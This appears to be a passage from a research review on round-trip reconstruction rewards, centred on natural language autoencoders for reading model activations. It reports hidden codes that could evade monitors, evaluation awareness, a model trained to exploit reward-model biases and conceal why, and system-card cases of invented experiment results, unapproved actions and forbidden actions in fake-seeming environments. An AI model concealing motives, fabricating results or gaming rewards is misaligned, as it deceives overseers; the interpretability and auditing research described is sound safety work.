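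Comparing pixels is simple but can give the worse image a higher score. Suppose the target is a black line one pixel wide on a white background. Drawing the line one pixel too far to the left makes twice as many pixels wrong as omitting it, because the errors occur both where the line is and where it should be. A neural network that measures visual similarity would probably score the shifted line higher, but using one brings back a learned recognizer whose errors the generator can exploit.

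The copying problem from translation also arises here. An SVG file can contain a bitmap image, so a generator could embed the target picture and get a perfect score without drawing anything. A rule can forbid embedded images, but the generator could still cover the canvas with thousands of tiny coloured squares, which would look right but be nearly impossible to edit. The reward would need a penalty for length or complexity to discourage this.

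### Describing code and writing it again

In the round-trip test of Allamanis and colleagues, both directions are learned and only the comparison is exact. If $M$ is the model describing the code $x$, and $M^{-1}$ is the same model writing code from the description, the score is

$$\text{RTC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim M^{-1}(y)}\left[\text{sim}(\hat{x}, x)\right],$$

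where $\text{sim}$ is 1 if the new code $\hat{x}$ passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The description's contribution is the gain over an uninformative comment $\epsilon$:

$$L(x) = \text{RTC}(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim M^{-1}(\epsilon)}\left[\text{sim}(\hat{x}, x)\right].$$

The correlation with the standard measure, 0.96 on HumanEval, also held on ARCADE, a set of data-science problems. Model size alone doesn't explain the correlation, because the two measures also agreed closely across three models of the same size. On 5,961 pieces of code from 58 open-source Python projects, descriptions by Gemini Pro raised the score by 21.5 points and those by the smaller Gemini Nano 2 by 7.0.

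A round-trip reward can score a good description highly even when it shares no wording with a human's. In a test on code edits, one edit replaced "localhost" with its numerical address. The model reproduced the edit exactly from each of three generated descriptions, but their average BLEU score against the human reviewer's comment was below 2 out of 100 because the comment was about something else.

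In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers and found that models trained to describe code were usually rewarded for similarity to a human-written description. One exception, the 2019 system CoaCor, is close to a round trip. It uses the description as a search query and bases the reward on how highly a search model ranks the right piece of code. The description only has to distinguish that code from the other candidates, which takes much less detail than rewriting the code from the description would.

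If the output is a program, tests can make the return trip unnecessary. In *CodePivot*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to translate Python into nine other programming languages. Each test pairs an input text with the expected output text, so the same tests work in every language and nobody has to translate the program back into Python. After supervised training on example translations and reinforcement learning on the tests, the 7-billion-parameter model translated from Python better than DeepSeek-R1, which is almost 100 times larger. English sentences have no such tests, so the translation systems for Wolof and Aymara needed a return trip.

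### A function with an off-by-one bug

Suppose a programmer wants a function that adds the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, and writes this:

```python
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        s += i
    return s
```

Suppose a Python function `total(n)` is meant to add the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, but it uses `range(1, n)`, which stops at $n-1$, so `total(5)` returns 10 instead of 15. One model describes the function as "adds the whole numbers from 1 to n", and another as "adds the whole numbers from 1 up to but not including n". A third model then writes a function from each description without seeing the original.

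| Description | New result for n = 5 | Same as the original code (10)? | Same as the intended result (15)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague: "from 1 to n" | 15 | No | Yes |
| Literal: "up to but not including n" | 10 | Yes | No |

Suppose a model describes buggy code vaguely, and the description regenerates correct code. The regenerated code then fails a comparison with the original's behavior. The failure shows that the description and the original code disagree, but not which is wrong. A programmer who investigates would find the bug. But using the comparison as a training reward penalizes the model for describing what the programmer meant.

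Code regenerated from the literal description has the same bug, so the description gets full marks. The description is accurate and detailed enough to reproduce the code's behavior, but the score doesn't measure whether that behavior is correct. A reader who knows the function's purpose could spot the mistake in the words "not including n", but the score would give them no reason to look.

If the tests instead encode the intended result, the outcomes reverse, and the description that omits the bug gets the higher reward. Allamanis and colleagues avoided this conflict by using only projects whose code already passed its tests. The choice of inputs also matters. Both versions return 0 when $n = 0$, so a test suite with only that case would accept both descriptions under either standard.

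A real example from the same study shows that vague wording can also succeed by luck. The original code read the oldest item in a list of recent items and updated a count. One description said to "discard the oldest element", and the regenerated code removed the item instead of only reading it. It still passed, because that type of list drops its oldest item automatically when a new one arrives. A more literal description failed because it left out the condition for performing the step.

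### Translating mathematics into a proof language and back

*Lean* is a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step of a proof. To use it on an ordinary theorem, someone first has to translate the statement into Lean, a step called *formalization*. In a round-trip check, one model does this translation, a second model translates the Lean statement back into English, and a person or a third model compares the two English versions.

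Lean can check exactly whether a formal statement is well formed and whether a proof establishes it, but not whether the statement means the same as the English original. The round trip has to check the meaning, using learned models both to translate the statement back into English and to compare the result with the original.

Subtraction shows how a change in meaning can get through. Take the sentence "For every natural number $n$, $(n-1)+1=n$", with zero counted as a natural number. It is true in ordinary arithmetic. The obvious Lean version is

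```lean
∀ n : ℕ, (n - 1) + 1 = n
```

This statement is false when $n$ is 0. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so $0-1$ is 0 and the left side is 1. A model that translates the symbols back into English will probably still reproduce the original sentence word for word, so the round trip will get a perfect score.

A false claim can also become provable when it is translated into Lean. "For every natural number $n$, $n-(n+1)=0$" is false in ordinary arithmetic, where the answer is −1, but Lean can prove the corresponding statement about natural numbers. If a reward also favoured statements that a theorem prover can prove, training could make such translation errors more common, because they sometimes turn a hard or false claim into one that is easy to prove.

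Starting from the Lean side makes the comparison stricter. One model describes a Lean statement in English, another formalizes the English, and Lean checks a proof that the two formal statements are equivalent. A proof settles the comparison, but failure to find one may only mean that the prover wasn't good enough. The subtraction example also passes this check. The English leaves out the fact that subtraction stops at zero, and the second model writes the same Lean symbols by default, so the formal statements match even though a reader would take the English to mean something different.

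A better back-translator would state the convention, for instance by writing "where $0-1$ counts as 0". A round-trip reward does little to encourage this, because the shorter sentence already leads back to the right formula. The score also can't show how often such errors occur, because it doesn't distinguish accepted mistakes from correct translations. To estimate the rate, people who know both the mathematics and Lean's conventions have to read a sample of the accepted statements.

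### Round-trip training for chemistry

The chemistry system of Kong and colleagues uses a learned model for the return trip and rules only for some simple checks. It represents each molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES. A program can check that a SMILES string describes a possible molecule, but not that the molecule is the right product of a reaction.

The experiments used two pairs of opposite tasks. In the first pair, *reaction prediction* goes from the starting ingredients to the product, and *retrosynthesis* goes from a product to ingredients that could make it. The second pair goes from a molecule to an English description and back. The base model, ChemDFM, could already do all four tasks, but not consistently. When it described a molecule and then tried to reconstruct it from that description, it recovered exactly the same molecule only 17.0% of the time.

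During training, a frozen copy of ChemDFM computed the likelihood reward described earlier. The next table shows how often a full round trip reproduced the original exactly.

| Round trip | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients to product to ingredients | 54.7% | 82.1% |
| Molecule to description to molecule | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| Product to ingredients to product | 3.2% | 3.3% |

These gains show that training raised its intended measure, but comparing each direction separately with recorded answers gives better evidence. This stage of training used no paired examples, yet exact matches in reaction prediction rose from 55.9% to 60.1%. The score for generating molecules from descriptions barely improved, from 54.6% to 55.3%. Descriptions of molecules improved most, with BLEU rising from 24.4 to 38.0 on a 100-point scale.

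In retrosynthesis, exact matches fell from 17.1% to 15.1%, although other measures showed the predicted ingredients becoming more similar to the recorded ones. Kong and colleagues found that the trained model tended to write out the full reaction, while the recorded answers listed only the core ingredients. The reward may have encouraged this, since extra ingredients can make the product easier to predict, just as extra detail makes a caption easier to draw. Exact matching can also reject valid answers, because chemists can often make the same product in several ways.

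The round trip helped less when the model had already trained on paired examples. Exact matches rose from 66.0% to 66.5% in reaction prediction and from 31.1% to 32.3% in retrosynthesis. Reinforcement learning on the paired answers alone gave 65.0% and 31.1%, so the round trip did help. The gain was larger for generating molecules from descriptions, where exact matches rose from 49.4% to 54.7% with the round trip and to 50.4% without it.

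In the iterative version, Kong and colleagues alternated between reaction prediction and retrosynthesis four times, using two datasets whose reactions didn't match. Both directions kept improving at first, but some scores later declined. They suspect that the model had learned all it could from the data and begun to overfit. They also ran the loop with molecules alone, with the improved model writing the descriptions for the next round. Both directions improved again, though less steadily.

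The frozen scorer starts as an exact copy of the generator, so the round trip can reward mistakes they share, as when an image model scores its own pictures. Swapping the roles doesn't make the scorer independent, because each new scorer comes from the previous round. The recorded reactions in the test sets can expose these mistakes for known chemistry, but for a new molecule the most reliable check is to run the reaction.

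## How can reconstruction train a model to put another model's internal states into words?

Reconstruction can train a model to describe another model's internal states because each state serves as both the input and the correct answer. One model describes the state in English, a second model rebuilds the state from that description, and training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt state closer to the original. Nobody has a collection of internal states paired with correct English descriptions, so researchers depend on the round trip much more here than in chemistry, where Kong and colleagues could compare their system's predictions with recorded reactions.

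### Activations and earlier ways to read them

A language model breaks text into tokens and processes them in a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an *activation*, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. The model computes this list from the token and the text before it, so the list can contain information about the topic, the likely next word or the kind of person writing, but a person can't see that information by looking at the numbers.

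Researchers already had several tools for reading activations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that detects one property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, and it needs labelled examples. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, but someone must then work out what each entry represents. *Activation oracles* are language models that answer English questions about an activation, but training them requires questions whose answers researchers already know.

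*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (OpenAI, 2023) scored explanations with a partial round trip. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated one neuron in the smaller GPT-2 XL and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to simulate the neuron's activity on each token of a passage. The score measured how well the simulated activity correlated with the real one. Of about 307,000 neurons, just over 1,000 had explanations that scored at least 0.8. This method grades explanations but doesn't train the model that writes them, and it describes one neuron at a time instead of a whole activation vector.

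### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

The *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, is trained directly on the round trip from activation to text and back. Its two halves both start as copies of the model under study, called the target. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text. Its prompt is an instruction to describe a vector and includes a placeholder token. The activation, scaled by a constant, replaces that token's usual input. The *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. It keeps only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from, and a learned linear map converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

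If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the explanation that the verbalizer samples and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, the loss is the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - R(z)\|^2\right].$$

Squared error corresponds to a Gaussian likelihood, so by the Barber–Agakov bound, lowering it raises a lower bound on how much information the explanation carries about the activation. The researchers report it as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE),

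$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect recovery gives 1. If guessing the average has an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

One training step works as follows:

1. The target model processes a passage of text, and software records the activation of one token at a chosen layer.
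2. The verbalizer receives the activation and samples several explanations.
3. The reconstructor produces an activation from each explanation, which gives each one an error.
4. The reconstructor takes an ordinary regression step that reduces these errors.
5. The verbalizer takes a reinforcement learning step that makes the explanations with smaller errors more probable.

The sampled words break the chain of calculation, as LLaVA's captions did for images, so regression can train only the reconstructor, which comes after the break. For openly available target models, the researchers trained the verbalizer with GRPO. The reconstructor is a fixed scorer within each step but changes between steps. This makes it a co-trained inverse model, like the CycleGAN generator that learned to recover roof details from blank parts of a map.

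### Where the English comes from

The loop can't start with two untrained copies of the target, because the verbalizer has never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word and outputs nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both halves a *warm start*. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features most important to a language model for predicting what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write this list from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. After this training, the FVE was usually 0.3 to 0.4.

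Claude wrote these lists from the text alone, without seeing the activations, so they are guesses about what a model might represent. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and may introduce unknown biases. To limit these biases, they used mostly ordinary text instead of chats, where Claude might have speculated about an assistant's motives. Some of Claude's habits remained after the later training, including short paragraphs with topic headings.

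Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a KL penalty to help keep the explanations readable. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each gain of the same size takes several times as much training as the last. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

Reconstruction could improve while the explanations become less informative. To check for this, the researchers used five tests in which they knew something the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the text implies it. Scores rose during training for NLAs on three Claude models, although some gains were small. For example, accuracy on a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests,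 so FVE is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models.

To test whether the verbalizer had learned a general skill, it was also trained to answer questions about activations. It did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 that received the same question training without first learning to turn activations into text. However, more reinforcement learning did not always help, and training a model to reproduce the words that came before the activation often worked just as well with less compute.

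### Testing for hidden codes

To test for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote explanations and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. Paraphrasing an explanation, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and this drop didn't grow during training. If the explanations had relied on a code in the wording or punctuation, like the one in the football summaries, these changes would have lowered the FVE sharply.

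Two other rewrites lowered the FVE substantially. One removed contradictory claims to make the explanation coherent, and the other shortened it to two or three sentences. The drop in FVE may also have grown late in training. But both rewrites remove content, which should lower the FVE whether or not there is a code, so these results don't show whether there is one.

The test can't detect a code that depends on which claims appear. If the verbalizer mentioned gardening whenever the text was a legal contract, and the reconstructor learned the association, reconstruction would work just as well from a French sentence about gardening. The translation agents that used "punk" for "child" had this kind of code, which a careful paraphrase or translation could have preserved.

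The objective itself doesn't favour English. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations turned into garbled text while the FVE rose. The researchers haven't seen this in runs with the warm start, but they think enough training would probably produce a hidden code. Writing quality already declines steadily as training continues. Taking the logarithm of the reward may cause part of this decline, since informal experiments without the logarithm gave clearer writing at the same FVE.

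Copying is another shortcut, as it was in translation. The reconstructor consists of the target's own early layers, so if the verbalizer wrote out the original passage, the reconstructor could recompute the activation almost exactly. Some explanations quote parts of the passage word for word, but they can't copy all of it because explanations are limited to fewer than 500 tokens and the training passages are longer.

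### An independent version on a smaller model

Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. It described activations from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, in at most 128 tokens. After a warm start on about 50,000 examples, the describing model trained for 4,000 steps of GRPO. It wrote four descriptions of each activation, and the reward was the cosine similarity between the original activation and the reconstruction.

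Chalnev tested the round trip on 1,000 activations by describing each one, rebuilding it from the description and finding the closest match among the originals. The closest match was the right activation 95.7% of the time. But picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, and almost any specific detail about the passage can help, so the result doesn't show that a description contains what a reader would want to know.

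Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes. Another language model read each description and answered a yes-or-no question about the original text, while a probe answered the same question directly from the activation.

| Question | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
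| Positive or negative review? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Male or female subject? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Which language? | 99.5% | 50.7% |
| Which language, after multilingual training | 99.5% | 78.5% |

The descriptions were nearly as good as the probes for topic and tense, but no better than chance at identifying the language until Chalnev added multilingual text to the training data. They did even worse on arithmetic. Descriptions of the activation just before the answer to a problem such as 4 × 7 gave the right answer for 46% of problems with one-digit answers and for none with longer ones. They mostly gave common numbers such as 5 or 10. A probe could read the first digit of every two-digit answer from the same activations, so the describing model left out information that was there.

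A round-trip reward makes this kind of omission likely. Squared error and cosine similarity weight each part of an activation by its size, so a detail that barely changes the vector adds little to the reward, even when it is what a researcher wants to know. The absence of a detail from an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the activation doesn't contain it.

### Unexpected replies in Russian

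During pre-release safety testing of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the NLA to look for the causes of odd behaviour. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In one conversation where the model answered in Russian, the explanations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. Across five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the explanations mentioned that language long before the model switched to it, and rarely mentioned others.

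The references suggested that the model treated the user as a native speaker of another language. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data. This is some of the best evidence that NLAs can be useful, because the guess could have turned out to be wrong.

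In another case, the researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had computed 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, which the researchers interpret as the model registering the mismatch, not planning to deceive. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence an output, supported the explanation that the model had computed the answer early. Because explanations often include false details, the researchers use them as a source of hypotheses and look for independent evidence of this kind.

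### Steering with an edited explanation

The reconstructor can also be used to test whether an explanation has anything to do with the model's behaviour. The researchers edit the explanation, reconstruct an activation from both versions and take the difference, $\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z)$. They then add this difference to the target's real activation while it runs:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|},$$

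where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

In one experiment, Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation of its internal state at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers edited that explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were incoherent.

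The edited text contained the words "mouse" and "house", so the steering might have promoted those words without changing a plan. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. The researchers edited the explanations to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. Steering with this edit produced odd numbers much more often, and more often than steering with a random vector did. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

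Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a meaningful change in the model's activations. They are weaker evidence that the verbalizer's original explanation was accurate, because a person could also write two contrasting texts and steer the model with the difference between them.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognizes a safety test may not behave as it would in real use, which would make the results unreliable. In one Anthropic test, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, and in one run its written reasoning didn't mention suspecting a test, but the NLA explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

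To measure this *evaluation awareness* more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random tokens in each of the model's transcripts. A language model judged whether each one referred to a test, and a single positive judgement was enough to count the whole transcript as aware. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations. Since nobody can observe what the model really believes, the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected under three manipulations:

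- **Tests and real use.** More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, the rate was 16% in a test of destructive coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, but below 1% in ordinary conversations on the Claude website.
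- **Steering.** The researchers found a direction in the activations that separates prompts announcing a test from similar prompts that don't. Adding this direction raised measured awareness in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness.
- **Realistic rewording.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, although several of the differences were within the noise.

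Together, these results are fairly good evidence that the measure tracks something about testing, but each is less conclusive about whether the model believes it is being tested. Recognizing a benchmark's format could explain the first and third results, even if the model has no view about its own situation. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, but it adds the direction to the same activations that the verbalizer reads, so it partly tests whether the verbalizer can detect what the researchers added.

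The percentages also depend on the counting rule. If the judge wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, independently each time, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. The rule can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, partly because the measure samples only 50 of the thousands of tokens in a reply. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

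### An audit of a deliberately misaligned model

The most demanding test was an *auditing game*, in which an investigator tries to discover a flaw that researchers have trained into a model. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit errors in *reward models*, the networks that score a model's replies during training. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal its reason for doing so.

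The investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if its report established that the target knew its own odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to show one of these habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and found explanations that linked the habit to known reward-model biases.

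The NLA was trained only on general text, so it didn't learn about the invented study during its own training. But both halves started as copies of the flawed model, whose weights already contained information about the study. The verbalizer may have drawn on those weights instead of the activation. NLAs for a later layer also started as copies of the flawed model, but their explanations mentioned only some of the specific habits and not reward models, which suggests that the activation mattered. Information from the weights would still be useful to an auditor, because it would also show what the flawed model had learned.

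The advantage depended on what else the agent could use. When agents had only the first stage of the target's training data, they quickly found the invented study by searching for "reward model", and the NLA didn't help. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. It mainly helped them connect a habit with its cause, and even with it, most audits without training data failed.

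### Use in recent system cards

Anthropic now uses NLAs in the safety assessments it publishes with new models. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so explaining every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a more selective approach that the company had also used for Claude Opus 5. Other monitoring first flags worrying transcripts. A Claude-based investigator then uses an NLA to look for places where the internal state differs from what the model wrote, and people review the patterns it finds.

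In one coding session, an early version of the model wrote two strategies for a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". It had no tool for running code, and the explanations of its internal states at those words described an invented experiment. In another case, the model spent many simulated months giving sensible support to a user who had become heavily dependent on it, while the explanations described a graded exercise. Other patterns included leaving out an important caveat and treating a user as having approved an action when they hadn't. Anthropic considered none of the patterns a sign of significant misalignment. Monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts, so the findings don't show how common these patterns are in normal use.

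The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reports a rate of evaluation awareness in automated safety audits. An investigator with interpretability tools, probably including an NLA as before, reviews each transcript, and another model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings link the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored this high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

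As cheema argues, the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The September card described both a model that behaved well when its internal state indicated a test and one that took a forbidden action because the environment seemed fake. If the first pattern is more common, the audits may make the model look safer than it is in real use; if the second is, they would make it look more dangerous. A single rate combining both patterns doesn't show which way to correct the results.

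## Does accurate reconstruction show that an explanation is true?

An explanation can allow accurate reconstruction even if most of its specific claims are false. Accurate reconstruction shows only that the explanation carries enough information for one particular reconstructor to rebuild the activation. In tests of NLAs, explanations often got the general subject of a text right but most of the details wrong. Claims about what a model believes or intends matter most for safety, but there is much less evidence on their accuracy because researchers can rarely check them.

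### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

To count false claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sometimes made mistakes, then split each explanation into checkable claims about the text, sorted them by how specific they were, and judged whether the text supported them.

| Type of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
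|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | An alleged quotation from the text | 24% |

Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, an explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

The researchers then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim raised it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. But the results were too noisy to show which claims in a given explanation were true. The share of false claims also stayed roughly flat throughout training, though it might be expected to fall if true claims help reconstruction more.

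### An NLA that started from false descriptions

A 2026 experiment tested how much an NLA's explanations depend on its warm start, in which the verbalizer learns to imitate Claude's guesses. The researchers trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and varied only Claude's instructions.

Reinforcement learning soon removed irrelevant additions. In one version, every guess ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, and that sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 iterations. In another, Claude used metaphors expressing love for Carthage throughout the text, but after 200 iterations only 0.6% of explanations mentioned the city. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so irrelevant words left less room for information about the activation.

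False statements were much harder to remove. In a third version, Claude wrote statements that were related to the text but untrue. For a notice about a Latin American textile workshop, it wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the NLAs' claims about 1,000 new passages, giving partial credit for partly true ones. The researchers called a claim "plausible" if it was true of the passage, because nobody knew what the activation represented.

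| Warm start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses (control) | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with nearly the same reconstruction quality, but the control's claims were true about ten times as often. The control's claims also became less truthful as its reconstructions improved. Outputs that are wrong in a consistent way can be enough for a good reconstruction, as with the hypothetical generator that drew a dog for "cat".

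The researchers suggest two possible reasons why false explanations can still allow accurate reconstruction. First, a few true words may account for most of the reconstruction accuracy. Even when Claude was writing falsehoods, it almost always quoted the passage's final word correctly, and the last paragraph of an explanation usually discusses that word. An NLA trained to write only this last paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false statements may vary with the text in a regular way, so that the reconstructor learns what each type of falsehood indicates. The paraphrase test could miss such a code.

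The experiment used one small, older model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as in Anthropic's setup for the same model. The Opus 4.6 NLA made true claims far more often, although its FVE was only 0.61, so the 7.6% is a poor guide to larger models. The tenfold gap is still good evidence that FVE doesn't measure truth, because the experiment's two NLAs differed only in their warm start.

### Flipping one claim at a time

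Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether reconstruction depends on the individual claims in an explanation. A language model replaced one specific claim with a conflicting one and left the rest of the explanation unchanged. The reconstructor then rebuilt the activation from both versions. Dingeto scored each reconstruction $\hat h$ of the activation $h$ as

$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - c_0}{1 - c_0},$$

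where $c_0$ is the average cosine similarity between reconstructions and activations that don't belong together. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For an explanation $z$ and the same explanation with claim $c$ flipped, $z_{\neg c}$, the drop in score is

$$\Delta\tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c}).$$

A claim is *grounded* if this drop exceeds a threshold.

Explanations from a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had a reconstruction score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. The edits had to change only the claim. Another language model that Dingeto tried often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded. The model used for the audit made clean edits 99.3% of the time.

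The 2% is a lower bound, because reconstruction is not very sensitive to single claims. In a related control, Dingeto's method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flip test also missed 72% of grounded claims, the true share of grounded claims would be about 7.5%. This correction is rough because the control used broad topics rather than specific details, but it suggests that most specific claims would still be ungrounded.

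The score depended mostly on the explanation's general meaning. Paraphrasing the explanation lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.75, while hiding its content words lowered it to 0.04. The activations seemed to contain few of the details. Linear probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time after correction for chance, compared with about 18% for the general meaning. The verbalizer has learned to write specific sentences, so it probably guesses the missing details, and a wrong guess adds little reconstruction error.

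### Grounded and false

A claim can also be grounded without being true. To study this, Dingeto trained small language models on template stories with five facts: a character's name, a place, an object, an activity and a final discovery. The activation came from a point after the first three facts but before the last two, so it couldn't contain the activity or the discovery.

In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and later juggled and found a bead. The explanation described Mia at a market with a mirror, and said she then painted and found a shell. Its reconstruction score was 0.94. The table classifies three of the explanation's claims, and one from an NLA for a model that Dingeto trained differently. The numbers are how much the score fell when each claim was flipped.

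| | True of the story | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "forest" (0.32), from the other NLA | "market" (0.10) |
| **Not grounded** | "Mia" (0.01) | "shell" (0.00) |

"Mia" was correct, but the reconstruction score is no evidence for it, because another name would have scored almost as well. "Shell" was invented, but it did not lower the score. "Market" was false, yet the reconstructor used it, so the word had become part of a private code. The claim that Mia painted was also grounded, with a drop of 0.14, although the activation came from a point before any activity was mentioned.

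Private codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. For the facts involved, the share of claims that were grounded was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

Dingeto exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the verbalizer's explanations. The share of coded claims that were grounded then fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so a worse reconstructor alone doesn't explain the drop. The swap can therefore detect codes that the paraphrase test misses.

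The models were tiny and each fact had only 6 to 20 possible values, so the five-out-of-five result is weak evidence about how often codes appear in NLAs for large models. Dingeto attributes the false details in the released Qwen NLA mainly to information missing from the activation, not to a code.

### Training the target model instead

Dingeto first tried to improve the verbalizer. Rewarding it for grounded claims raised the reward but not the share of grounded claims in the separate audit, because the verbalizer mostly learned to merge and rearrange sentences. Choosing the most truthful of five explanations reduced the share of false claims only slightly, from 74.7% to 68.8%.

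Dingeto therefore proposes training the target model to keep chosen facts readable. The method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers that try to predict these facts from an activation. The target model and the classifiers train together on

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}},$$

where the first term is the usual loss for predicting text, the second is the classifiers' error, and $w$ sets the balance. The facts come from the text itself, so the model can't satisfy the second term by inventing a code with a reconstructor.

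RECAP worked almost perfectly on the synthetic stories. Explanations from new NLAs trained on the modified models gave the chosen facts correctly nearly every time, no private codes appeared in five runs, and the language loss rose by only 0.001 nats.

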